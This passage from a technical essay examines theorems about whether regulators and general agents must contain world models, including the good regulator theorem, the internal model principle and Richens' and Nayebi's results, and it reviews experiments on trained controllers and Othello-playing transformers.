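The attributed model looks like a world model in the AI sense, since it takes an action as one of its inputs. The observer supplied this predictor by copying the room's behaviour into the interpretation. The thermostat itself contains only a rule that turns "low" into "on" and "high" into "off".

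Consistency doesn't even test most of that model. When the room has to stay at level 2 or 3, only two of the model's eight combinations of level and action matter, heating at level 2 and not heating at level 3. The other six entries could be anything. An observer could attribute the belief that heating a room at level 3 cools it to level 1, and the belief map would still be consistent. A planner would need those entries to compare its action with the alternatives.

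Other odd cases also meet the weak definition of success. A detective who always accuses suspect 2 is a good regulator, because there is a regulating set in which suspect 2 did it. The clocks in Aberystwyth and Brighton also qualify, because their 12 matching joint states form a regulating set. An observer can therefore interpret each position of one clock as a true belief about the other. These beliefs change every hour, unlike the doorstop's, but nothing connects the clocks. Virgo and colleagues attribute the detective's rich model to feedback between the detective and the environment. The clocks have no such feedback, and the theorem doesn't require it.

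A larger regulating set R would make the result more informative. If the detective has to succeed whichever of the four suspects is guilty, R must contain a starting state for each one, and the prejudiced detective fails.

### Filtering that ignores observations

Earlier in 2025, Baltieri and colleagues proved that a model, as the internal model principle defines it, is a narrow case of attributed belief. They did this by comparing the principle with Bayesian filtering, the task of tracking a hidden state as it changes. A filter predicts the next hidden state, then uses each observation to correct the prediction.

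In the principle's sense, M models X if a map from the states of X onto those of M passes the clock test. Baltieri and colleagues use this map to attribute a belief about X to each state of M. The belief is the set of all states of X that map to that state. For example, when the 12-hour clock shows 3, the belief about the 24-hour clock is {3, 15}, and one tick later it is {4, 16}.

Baltieri and colleagues show that this is always a consistent form of filtering with sets of possibilities, but an unusual one, because observations never change the result. Someone who saw the 24-hour clock at 3 could rule out 16 an hour later, but the 12-hour clock moves to 4 regardless. To make this consistent, they attribute to the 12-hour clock a model vaguer than the truth, in which the 24-hour clock might show either 4 or 16 an hour after 3, so a reasoner with that model would learn nothing useful from seeing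 the 3.

This fits controllers that run by themselves when on target, like the switch that alternated between heating and cooling. It doesn't fit the two-state thermostat, which may go from "on" to either state, depending on the reading.

The beliefs that come from the principle also never overlap, since each state of X maps to only one state of M, although attributed beliefs in general may overlap. For example, the thermostat's largest regulating set for keeping the room below level 4 gives b(on) = {1, 2} and b(off) = {1, 2, 3}. Levels 1 and 2 are in both sets, so the room's level does not determine the thermostat's state. The thermostat is therefore not an image of the room, but an observer can still interpret its states as beliefs about the room.

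Virgo and colleagues describe this contrast using the distinction between "being a model" and "having a model" from Seth and Tsakiris's *Being a beast machine* (2018). Conant and Ashby's regulator is a model because its behaviour mirrors the system's, whereas an agent has a model if its states encode beliefs. In these terms, Baltieri and colleagues showed that being a model implies having one. Virgo and colleagues add that their own notion could also count as "being a model", since the beliefs belong partly to the observer.

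### Whether an attributed model is a fact about the system

The observer makes at least three choices: where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set to use. The last choice alone can change which beliefs the observer attributes to the agent. The thermostat that has to keep the room below level 4 has five regulating sets. Depending on which one the observer picks, "off" can mean that the room is at level 3 or only that it is below 4.

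An observer has the same freedom in attributing probabilistic beliefs. Virgo and colleagues (2021) describe a device that counts heads and tails, which an observer can interpret as estimating a coin's bias. They suggest that the observer could also interpret it as deciding between two particular biases. Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.7, and the device has counted ten heads and no tails. For the same counts, the attributed probability of another head is 0.92 if every bias was equally likely at first, and 0.70 if only those two were possible.

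The difficulty is worse for an observer who sees only behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of beliefs and goal. An observer can always say that the agent believes it must act exactly as it does or lose all chance of success. They concede that such an attribution will rarely explain anything, and that their framework cannot yet rank attributions from better to worse.

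Their work also shows how far an attributed belief can be from what the evidence supports. Suppose an agent needs to succeed at least once and cannot tell whether it has. Nine times in ten, its first step succeeds and takes it to a place where action A would bring a second, useless success. Otherwise the step fails and takes it to a second place, where it needs action B to succeed. The two places look the same to its sensors. The agent should always choose B, since its choice matters only in the second place. An observer may then attribute to the agent certainty that it is in the second place, even though the odds are nine to one against.

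This also doesn't settle the form in which an agent holds its beliefs. McGregor and colleagues point out that a person can believe a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both beliefs are true in the same states of the world, so describing a belief as a set of states cannot distinguish them.

However, the observer cannot attribute just any beliefs to a device. Once somebody has specified a model and a belief map, the device's dynamics determine whether they are consistent, and an experimenter could in principle measure those dynamics. Some devices permit only trivial interpretations. In the probabilistic version, for example, if every input might take a device from any state to any other, the observer must assign the same belief to every state. Virgo and colleagues therefore consider the patterns that make an interpretation possible a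 "real" property of the system, though the interpretation is optional.

A thermostat miswired to heat after "high" and not after "low" has no regulating set for levels 2 and 3, and no observer can interpret it as keeping this room at those levels. But an observer could attribute to it a model in which the heater cools the room. In such a room the thermostat would alternate correctly between the two levels, so the beliefs attributed to it are consistent but wrong about the real room.

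The triviality arguments about computation are an older version of this dispute. In one, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. If so, a rock runs every such program, and saying that a brain runs one would mean little. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the argument fails and that a proper account of implementation places strong constraints on a system. In the forum post *caio petroncini's shortform*, petroncini summarizes the reply as requiring that the system also handle inputs that did not occur. petroncini adds that a computer's voltages have a fixed translation into bits before any program runs, which Putnam's rock lacks.

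Belief maps largely meet both demands. The consistency rule covers every reading that the attributed model allows, and b depends only on the agent's present state, so an observer cannot adjust b afterwards. The first demand does not constrain the clocks, though, because they have no inputs to vary.

Similar disagreements surround the free energy principle, a theory that describes organisms as if they were inferring the causes of their sensations. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* describes a fictionalist view, on which representations in the brain are useful models that belong to scientists. *A tale of two densities* takes the middle position that an organism embodies its current beliefs but only "entails" the model behind them, which is not one of its internal structures. The thermostat fits this description well, because its two states carry the beliefs but it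 doesn't contain the rule for how rooms respond to heaters.

An attributed model seems to be a fact about the device, the environment and the goal together. Attributing one is therefore a testable claim, but someone who searches inside the device may find nothing that corresponds to the model.

Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the observer's role. One could study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set at once, score the alternatives numerically, or prioritize the goal of staying in existence, as some biologists do. Ruffini's definition, based on shared information, needs no belief map and can be applied to a single run. A stricter task can also leave the observer fewer choices. When the thermostat has to keep the room at level 2 or 3 instead of just below 4, it has one regulating set instead of five.

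## Theorems about agents with many goals

An observer who can assign an agent any goal and any beliefs can explain any behaviour. Richens and colleagues remove this freedom by fixing a large set of goals in advance and measuring the agent's success in the real environment. If the agent does well enough, one can estimate the environment's actual transition probabilities from its choices, within a calculated error. These estimates form a predictor that takes an action as an input, which neither theorem from the 1970s provides.

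### The agent and its goals

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. In state s, action a leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), whatever happened earlier. The agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

A goal is made up of sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies some states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step, or eventually. Sub-goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. In one example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

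The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomising. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time. The definition applies regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

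### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose when an old furnace runs in a cold house, the house is warm an hour later with probability 0.7. We want to learn this number from an agent that controls the furnace, so we let it choose between two tasks. It chooses the first by switching the furnace on immediately, and the second by leaving it off. This opening action only signals its choice. In both tasks, the agent must then run the furnace in the cold house ten times. The agent succeeds at the first task if at most k of these runs warm the house, and at the second if more than k do.

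| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better opening action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | off |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | off |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | on |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | on |

As k rises, the best possible agent changes its opening action from "off" to "on" at k = 7. Richens and colleagues' method estimates the probability by subtracting a half from this value and dividing by the number of runs, which gives (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. With ten runs, any probability between roughly 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the change at k = 7, and more runs narrow this range.

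An imperfect agent may choose the less likely task, but only if the two chances are close enough. With δ = 0.1, the agent still has to change at k = 7, because at all other values of k the gap between the chances is more than wide enough to rule out the less likely task. With δ = 0.5, the agent can change at k = 6, 7 or 8.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The method uses only the agent's opening actions, so it works on an agent whose internals are secret, unlike probes of a network's internal activity.

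### The size of the error

The theorem states that for every transition probability P, the estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the maximum depth of the goals. Each run of the furnace takes two sub-goals, one for running it in the cold house and one for the result, and the opening action adds one more. A depth of 101 therefore allows 50 runs. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. At a depth of 1,001 it is about 0.02.

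Greater depth can offset a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9) on goals up to depth 901 has the same error bound of 0.07. For any δ below 1, the error goes to zero as the depth increases.

The bound is looser, relative to the probability, for rare events. If P = 0.001, then at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 the error can be as large as 0.005, five times the probability. The agent could treat such a transition as impossible and still satisfy the premises. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth need only a sparse model of the more common transitions. An overseer who wants to use the recovered model to check for rare accidents would therefore need an agent that is competent at much deeper goals.

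### An experiment on agents that already had a model

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state could have at most five outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

In the simpler version, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. For the old furnace, the probability of three successes in a row is 0.343, of one failure 0.3, and of four successes in a row 0.240. An optimal agent therefore prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes. These two choices alone show that the probability of success is between 0.68 and 0.72.

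With goals up to depth 10, the mean error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the agents with the least experience to 0.066 for those with the most. At depth 50 it fell from 0.157 to 0.034, and at depth 600 from 0.155 to 0.031. Agents at every level of experience failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still worked because their average failure rate was low.

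The agents in this experiment were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to choose between the runs. The method had no access to these estimates, so recovering them tested the method. But the experiment couldn't show that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

The remaining error seems to come mostly from what the agents failed to learn, which deeper questions can't reveal. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 100 state-action pairs, so 10,000 steps give about 100 observations of each. When a probability of 0.2 is estimated from 100 observations, the estimate is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error at depth 600.

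The simpler goals are also hard to test in practice. If the furnace must succeed 50 times in a row, even the best possible agent succeeds about once in 56 million attempts, so nobody could measure an agent's failure rate by watching it try. The goals in the main proof don't have this problem, because one of the two tasks always has at least a one-half chance of success.

### Immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove a second theorem, about agents that are optimal only for immediate goals, which are met when the next state is in some set. Such an agent's policy puts no limits on any transition probability, because the agent only needs to know which action gives the best chance of reaching each set. If it runs the furnace whenever the goal is a warm house, we learn only that the house is at least as likely to be warm with the furnace on as with it off. The chances could be 90% and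 10%, or 51% and 50%.

The policy therefore still reveals which probabilities are larger, but not how large they are. Deeper goals reveal the sizes because they compare different numbers of successes in repeated trials. A lottery with known odds can do the same in one step, as it did for the regulator that had to remember ten coin flips. So the second theorem shows that one kind of short-range goal is too coarse to test an agent's predictions, not that only long-range planners need accurate ones.

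The deep goals in the main proof require little planning, and only the choice of the first action takes any thought. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that an agent can complete the trials by moving at random, because it will eventually return to the right state and there is no deadline.

### From the policy to the agent

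Richens and colleagues consider their theorem less ambiguous than Conant and Ashby's, which they think shows only that a regulator has a deterministic policy. That policy may be constant, like keeping a shutter closed, and they don't regard determinism as meaningful evidence of a model. Their own theorem excludes constant policies, because an agent that always opened with "on" would be choosing a nearly impossible task when k = 0. Their conclusion is much stronger, as they say, but so is their premise, since Conant and Ashby's regulator has to succeed at only one task.

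Their title says that general agents "contain" world models, but they prove that the policy determines one, which is a different claim. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but someone who has the product may be unable to find them.

In this case the model is at least easy to find. With 50 runs per question, a binary search locates the change in about six questions per transition, so the 2,000 transitions in the test environment would take about 12,000 questions.

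The information must also be inside the agent before it is given the question, because the method uses only the agent's first action, which it takes before it can try anything out. Wentworth's device of removing the evidence before giving the task has the same effect. An agent that could run the furnace a few dozen times before committing itself would not need to know the probability in advance, and could instead follow Brooks's idea of using the world as its own model.

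So the agent does contain the information in a world model, but this result doesn't show how the agent stores it. Two devices could answer the ten-run questions about the furnace in different ways. One stores the number 0.7 and calculates which task is more likely. The other has a list of eleven answers, "off" for k from 0 to 6 and "on" for k from 7 to 10. Their policies are identical, and the method recovers the same estimate from both, even though the second device never predicts whether the house will be warm.

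The devices differ in how they can be altered. If a mechanic repairs the furnace so that it works nine times in ten, changing the stored number to 0.9 corrects all of the first device's answers. In the second device's list, the answers for k = 7 and k = 8 must be changed separately. Changing only the answer for k = 8 would leave a list that fits no probability, because it would switch to "on" at 7, back to "off" at 8 and to "on" again at 9. Only the first device has an organised part that stands for the furnace's reliability, while the second has just a pattern across its answers. The theorem depends only on the policy, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

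The number of possible goals is a good reason to expect some structure in a real agent, since it could not store a list for every goal. With 20 states and 5 actions, a sub-goal can be any set of the 100 state-action pairs at any of the three times, which gives about 4 × 10³⁰ sub-goals before the agent combines any of them. An agent that handles all of these must calculate its answers somehow, and a stored transition function would be a compact basis for the calculation. But this reasoning depends on limits on the agent's size that are not part of the theorem. The proof uses only a small set of goals, and a list for those would fit easily in a computer's memory.

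Richens and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, since they don't claim that the agent plans with the model. They also aim to recover the environment's true dynamics, not the agent's beliefs. If we assume instead that the agent does well according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, but this version already assumes that the agent has a model.

Harwood and colleagues raise a different objection. They find the class of goals unnatural and point out that success at these goals is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. An agent that correctly answers questions about how often a furnace works obviously has that information. The maintenance robot's choice between a repair and an engineer is more natural, but it shows only which option is more likely to succeed.

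Richens and colleagues suggest that many other sets of simple tasks would be sufficient. This is plausible, but each set would need its own proof. Harwood and colleagues' calculation shows how much about the environment a single ordinary goal leaves out. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the optimal policy for one reward function carries about 46 bits of information, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities. Their result holds whether the agent maximises reward over a fixed period, discounts future reward, or maximises its long-run average.

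### Good performance on average

The main theorem requires the agent to stay within its allowed failure rate on every goal. Nayebi requires only a low average failure rate over a specified set of tests, and also allows the agent to choose at random.

The proof treats each choice between two tasks as a bet on which is more likely to succeed. Suppose one task succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. An agent that picks the worse task a fraction w of the time succeeds with probability 0.7 − 0.4w, so its failure rate relative to the best choice is 0.4w/0.7, or about 0.57w. If that rate is at most 0.05, the agent picks the worse task at most 9% of the time. But when the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always picks the worse task has a failure rate of only 0.04. A low failure rate therefore shows that an agent usually picks the better task when the probabilities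 are far apart, but reveals little about its choices when they are close.

In a fully observed environment, Nayebi uses the same kind of either-or goals as Richens and colleagues and bounds the average error of the recovered probabilities. With an average failure rate of 0.02 and 2,500 trials per question, the bound is about 0.065. More trials reduce the bound, but never below the average failure rate, because an agent could be perfect on 98% of the transitions and have no information about the rest. The theorem fits real agents better than one that requires competence everywhere, but it gives less assurance about any particular transition.

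The recovered model can predict the results of actions, but even an exact transition function would not always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with a pair of environments that can be pictured as two houses, each with a hidden coin toss that affects the temperature. The first house is warm after heads, whatever the furnace does. The second is warm after heads if the furnace is off, and after tails if it is on. In both houses, the chance of warmth is one half with either action, so the transition function is the same. Suppose the furnace was off and the house was warm, which means the coin landed heads. With the furnace on, the first house would still have been warm, but the second would have been cold.

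### Hidden states and memory

Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the environment's state. In each test, such an agent bets on whether the observations that follow a specified sequence of actions will belong to a given set. Nayebi uses the term "predictive world model" for any internal mechanism that suffices to determine or approximate the probabilities in these tests.

Bets at even odds can only show which side is more likely, so Nayebi recovers the probabilities by offering lotteries with different odds, as with the ten coin flips. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average failure rate of δ, the mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a perfect agent, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05. A failure rate of just 0.01 triples this bound to 0.15.

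These are separate predictions, without a rule for updating them as observations come in. Another theorem recovers such a rule, but assumes that all other predictions can be calculated from a fixed, finite set by linear equations. Nayebi expects this assumption to hold in restricted settings that can be reset, and suggests using separate predictions in open-ended ones.

The result about memory comes closest to describing the inside of an agent. Suppose a thermostat reads 60°F on two occasions. The first time, the walls are warm, and with the furnace off, the air has an 80% chance of being above 60°F an hour later. The second time, the walls are cold, and the chance is 20%. A thermostat with no memory of anything before the current reading must make the same bet both times, or choose its bet with the same probabilities. Its average failure rate is then at least 0.375. If a thermostat does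 better, something inside it must differ between the two occasions.

This conclusion about internal states doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation. Unlike Wentworth's theorem, it doesn't require the agent to play perfectly or have the smallest possible memory. But the memory could be a complete recording of past readings, since Nayebi defines it as any function of the history that determines the agent's choices. The theorem implies that the agent must preserve certain differences, but doesn't specify how it organises them.

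The same limit applies to two further results with more ambitious names. If the tests fall into separate groups, such as some about heating and some about lighting, Nayebi derives "informational modularity", which means that the memory preserves the differences that matter within each group. A single memory that stores all these differences mixed together would qualify, so the result doesn't imply separate modules. The second result is that if the correct bets change between regimes, such as summer and winter, the memory must also differ between the regimes wherever that matters. A thermostat with a switch for the season would satisfy this, though Nayebi compares variables that track the regime to emotions.

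A final result is that two agents with the same tests and failure rates that approach zero have memories that match one to one, provided neither stores more than the clear bets require. This condition matters because an agent with spare capacity may keep irrelevant details.

### Random choices, simpler goals and partial models

Cifuentes extends Richens and colleagues' theorem to agents that randomise, still requiring them to do well on every goal. The failure rate δ must then be below one half, because an agent that chooses its first action by tossing a fair coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

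The theorem also holds when the agent can't observe the full state, even if every state looks the same to it, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent may achieve such a goal without ever finding out that it has. To choose the right opening action, it must still know the transition probabilities, although it couldn't have learned them from its own observations. If the goals referred only to observations and every state looked the same, the agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. Cifuentes also warns that a penalty for taking a long time might make the result false. Nayebi's tests avoid the problem of goals that refer to unobserved states because they use observations instead, but they reveal only the part of the environment that affects those observations.

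Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the formal language, a task such as "at most 25 successes in 50 runs" is a list of every order in which the successes could occur, and such lists grow exponentially with the number of runs. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The alternatives are a run of successes and a run of failures, as in Richens and colleagues' experiment, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than before. The proof for imperfect agents covers only those that don't randomise, and it still has the practical drawback that long runs almost never succeed.

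All these theorems concern models of every transition, but an agent might need only a partial model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict the results only of affordances, meaning the actions a situation offers for achieving an intended effect. Using such a model leaves far fewer possibilities to search and improves the estimates of how good each action is.

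One experiment gave the search a perfect simulator and varied how accurately it identified the relevant actions. Greater accuracy improved performance, while wrong affordances led to catastrophic failures despite the perfect simulator, especially when the search had a small budget. An examiner who recovered an agent's transition function would therefore still not know which actions the agent searches among, which matters a great deal for its behaviour.

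### Regulation as compression

Ruffini asks whether a regulator makes the world's output easier to describe, and uses no set of goals. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a record x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A temperature record that stays at 65°F has a very short program, while a record that follows the weather needs a longer program. If the record has complexity b with the regulator off and a with it on, the gap is Δ = b − a.

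The world W and the regulator R are themselves deterministic programs that interact for a fixed number of steps. Ruffini says that the regulator contains a model of the world if the two share information:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

The mutual information between the regulator and the world is the number of bits saved by describing the two together instead of separately. No part of the regulator has to copy the world's dynamics or predict the effects of actions.

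Ruffini treats each pair of programs that would produce the observed record as a possible explanation, and halves its prior probability for every extra bit of length. The main theorem states that, for some constant C,

P((W, R) | x) ≤ C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^−Δ

Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world.

This conclusion doesn't follow. A regulator can't share more information than it contains, so M(W:R) is at most K(R), apart from a small constant. Ruffini mentions that a sharper bound has an extra factor of 2^−K(R), but leaves it out to keep the focus on M and Δ. Putting it back cancels any advantage from shared information, so the bound is at most about C · 2^−Δ for every explanation. The gap makes all explanations of the two records equally improbable, because any world that can produce the unregulated record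 must be complicated.

A regulator that keeps a shutter closed is a counterexample to the intended reading. Suppose the world's output is very complex with the shutter open and constant with it closed. The difference in complexity may be thousands of bits, but "keep the shutter closed" is a very short program that shares almost no information with the world. No explanation of the two outputs in which the regulator has more information about the world is much shorter, either. A constant action is enough here, as in the 1970 theorem, because the regulator has only one task.

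A weaker claim still holds. If two explanations have equally complex worlds and equally complex regulators, each additional bit of information shared between world and regulator doubles the odds in favour of the explanation that has it. Applying this requires separate evidence that the regulator is complex, which the gap doesn't provide. Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general, so Ruffini suggests estimating the gap with a file compressor such as gzip. That would measure how much simpler the regulator makes the output, but not how much information the regulator contains about the world.

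## Whether trained AI systems fit the theorems

Language models violate most of the premises of both 1970s theorems. Some trained controllers come closer to satisfying them, and the internal model principle is a good guide to what to look for inside those controllers. For other networks, the best evidence of world models comes from experiments.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's regulator is exactly optimal, doesn't randomise unnecessarily and has access to the full state of the system. To apply their theorem to a language model, we have to decide what the system is. Suppose the state is the text so far, and the action is the model's list of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model then receives the full state. But even an untrained network produces the same list whenever it is given the same text, so the theorem's conclusion holds by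 construction and we learn nothing about the model from it.

Suppose instead that the state is the part of the world that the text describes. This choice is more relevant to world models, but the model then receives only a description of the state, which may be incomplete or false. The model can also respond differently to two descriptions of the same state, in which case its action isn't a function of the state.

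Either way, trained systems are not exactly optimal. Even small networks that learn a single board game narrowly miss perfect prediction. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) scored such networks on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and perfect prediction gets 1, and their average scores ranged from 0.988 to 0.997.

It is also doubtful that trained systems meet the simplicity condition. A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to the listed probabilities, and different picks can lead to different outcomes. Wentworth's repaired theorem has a stricter requirement, that the regulator's memory be as small as possible. But a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has access to all the text in its context. Like the regulator with access to a written record of the coin flips, it doesn't have to compress that text.

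### The internal model principle

The internal model principle requires an error that goes to zero, a controller that runs by itself once it is on target, and an exosystem with fixed dynamics that the controller cannot influence. A language model's prediction error never reaches zero, because what people write is partly unpredictable. The model doesn't run by itself, because each new message changes its internal activity even when the conversation is going well. Its users aren't an exosystem of this kind, because they read its answers and respond to them.

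A language model runs autonomously while it writes a long answer, apart from the random sampling of tokens, because its only new input is the last token it produced. But it has no outside signal to track during that time. A robot has such signals, but it usually has to keep reacting to noise, and Baltieri and colleagues point out that a controller that does so is not autonomous.

Wonham cautions that the internal model principle captures only a primitive "intelligence." The principle leaves out learning, so it describes what a finished controller must contain if it succeeds, but not whether training will produce such a controller.

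*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) studies this question for small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The networks learned while acting on an environment that responded to them. They first learned to react in proportion to the error, and only later learned something like proportional-integral-derivative control. They also learned to represent low frequencies before high ones. A network whose training stops early may therefore control its plant fairly well without the internal model that perfect control would require.

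### Approximate versions

An approximate good regulator theorem is easy to prove when there are finitely many states and actions. The outcome entropy depends continuously on the regulator's probabilities, so a regulator that brings this entropy close enough to the minimum must behave almost like some exactly optimal regulator. But the approximate theorem has the same weakness as the original, because a regulator that nearly always keeps the shutter closed is close to optimal and needs no information about the state.

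*An approximate internal model principle* (Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias, 2008) extends Sontag's theorem to systems whose output settles near its resting value. Suppose the output reacts to changes in the input, but the output and its first few derivatives eventually stay within a bound proportional to a small number ε. The system must then contain a subsystem that can generate each input with an error also proportional to ε. In the paper's example, a bacterium adapts perfectly if enzymes remove methyl groups from two forms of a receptor at the same rate. If the rates differ by ε, it adapts approximately and contains an approximate integrator.

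This theorem is hard to apply to a trained network. It covers systems with one input and one output, and describes what happens as ε shrinks, so it doesn't determine how good the model must be in one network with an error of, say, 5%. It also assumes that the system's equations vary smoothly with ε all the way to zero. That excludes controllers that reduce the error by raising the gain, because the gain grows without limit as ε shrinks. The proportional controller with a gain of 99 left an error of 0.01 and had no model of the setting. A small error in a trained network could also be due to high gain.

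Nayebi avoids assuming exact optimality in a different way, by requiring only that the agent perform well on average on tests of prediction. This condition fits trained agents better, but the task no longer resembles regulation.

### Networks that cancel a disturbance

The internal model principle fits best when a network has to cancel a steady or periodic disturbance. *Self-optimizing adaptive optics control with Reinforcement Learning for high-contrast imaging* (2021) describes a small recurrent network that tilts a telescope's mirror to keep an image still. In a simulation, vibrations at 13, 37 and 91 Hz shook the image in one direction, and three others shook it in the other. The trained network left about a sixth as much motion as an integrator with the best gain. The integrator made the 91 Hz vibration worse.

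If the network contains an internal model, an examiner could hold the measured error at zero and see the commands keep oscillating at the vibrations' frequencies. The controller acts 1,000 times a second, so near its settled motion it should have modes that rotate by about 4.7°, 13.3° and 32.8° per step and decay very slowly or not at all. The examiner would have to keep feeding the network its own previous command, since the oscillation may depend on that input.

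The model can also be a memory loop instead of a set of oscillators. *Improving mechanical ventilation for patient care through repetitive control* (2020) uses a loop that stores one full period of the signal and replays it, which reproduces any signal with that period. An examiner who finds no oscillators should therefore also look for a stored copy of the signal.

In a laboratory version of the telescope experiment, the researchers trained a network on a single vibration whose size and frequency changed every 500 steps. The network then reduced vibrations at every frequency they tested, without further training. Its weights can't contain one fixed frequency, so it presumably estimates the frequency from recent measurements and keeps it in memory. The classical principle doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the exosystem's dynamics never change.

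A constant disturbance is simpler still. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) studied networks that control the magnets of a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma for fusion research. Networks from 2022 computed each command from only the latest measurements and targets. Without a memory they couldn't contain an integrator, and the electric current in the plasma settled noticeably off target. Tracey and colleagues gave the network the average error since the start of the run as an extra input, which greatly reduced the steady error in simulations.

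The principle would lead us to expect this result, and the model here is a copy of a constant signal's dynamics. An average is not quite an integrator, though, because under a constant error an integral keeps growing while an average stops changing. A fixed response to the average therefore might not remove the error completely. The engineers also put the averaging outside the network, so anyone who examined only the network would miss it.

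In *A2*, Lu and Liu (2019) did look inside a recurrent network, one that had to hold an underwater platform in place against periodic forces in three directions. At their peaks, the forces exceeded the thrusters' limit by 30% to 50%, and their size, period and timing varied from run to run. Lu and Liu translated the network's memory into a finite set of states, six of which occurred in at least 17 of 20 runs. One was the starting state, and in the other five the thrusters pushed at full power in different combinations of directions. In 14 of the 20 runs, the memory settled into cycles among these six states, in step with the forces.

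This correlation does not show that the network has copied the disturbance's dynamics. The thrusters were too weak to stop the platform from moving, so the network's measurements also rose and fell with the forces. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) shows how periodic measurements alone can produce a cycle in a trained network. The observations drive the network's memory around a closed loop, although its own dynamics damp any deviation from that loop. If we cut the sensor wire, this kind of cycle should stop, whereas an internal oscillator would keep going.

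*On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reports a network that comes closer to passing this test. The correct output depended on the time within a repeating ten-step cycle. Early in training, the network's memory settled to a fixed point when the input stayed constant. Later it began to oscillate, with a period that approached ten steps as training continued. This is good evidence that the network copied the dynamics of the cycle, but it had no plant to control.

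### Board positions

Othello-GPT is the classic test case for world models in transformers. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it in 2022 to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. Probes could still read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When the team edited this activity across several layers to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. Editing a single layer also worked, though less well.

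Later researchers found a simpler encoding of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts that linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's activity, are over 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer if they label pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, though only the edits show that a network uses the information.

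Chawla and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of games with different rules. In one variant, only the outermost trapped pieces change colour. In another, trapped pieces disappear. Edits based on probes from one game changed the predicted moves in another nearly as well as edits based on that game's own probes, so the networks didn't form a separate representation of the board for each game.

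A third variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares, and the network learned the same board under both sets of names. The directions representing the board in the two versions looked unrelated at first, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation per layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way.

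These results support the claim that the networks have a "model" in the weakest sense, a map from states to actions. They also go further than Conant and Ashby's theorem, because the map passes through an internal encoding of the state. The networks update this encoding after every move, which requires some information about the rules. The edits do not show that a network computes the results of possible moves and compares them, and predicting legal moves doesn't require this. Chawla and colleagues use "world model" to mean a representation of the current state, which they distinguish from a predictor of what actions will do.

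How much a network relies on such an encoding depends on its training. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), transformers learned to solve Rubik's cubes. Those explicitly trained to model the cube had more accurate internal encodings of it, and editing their encodings to represent a different cube was more likely to make them choose a good move for that cube.

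### A map of Manhattan

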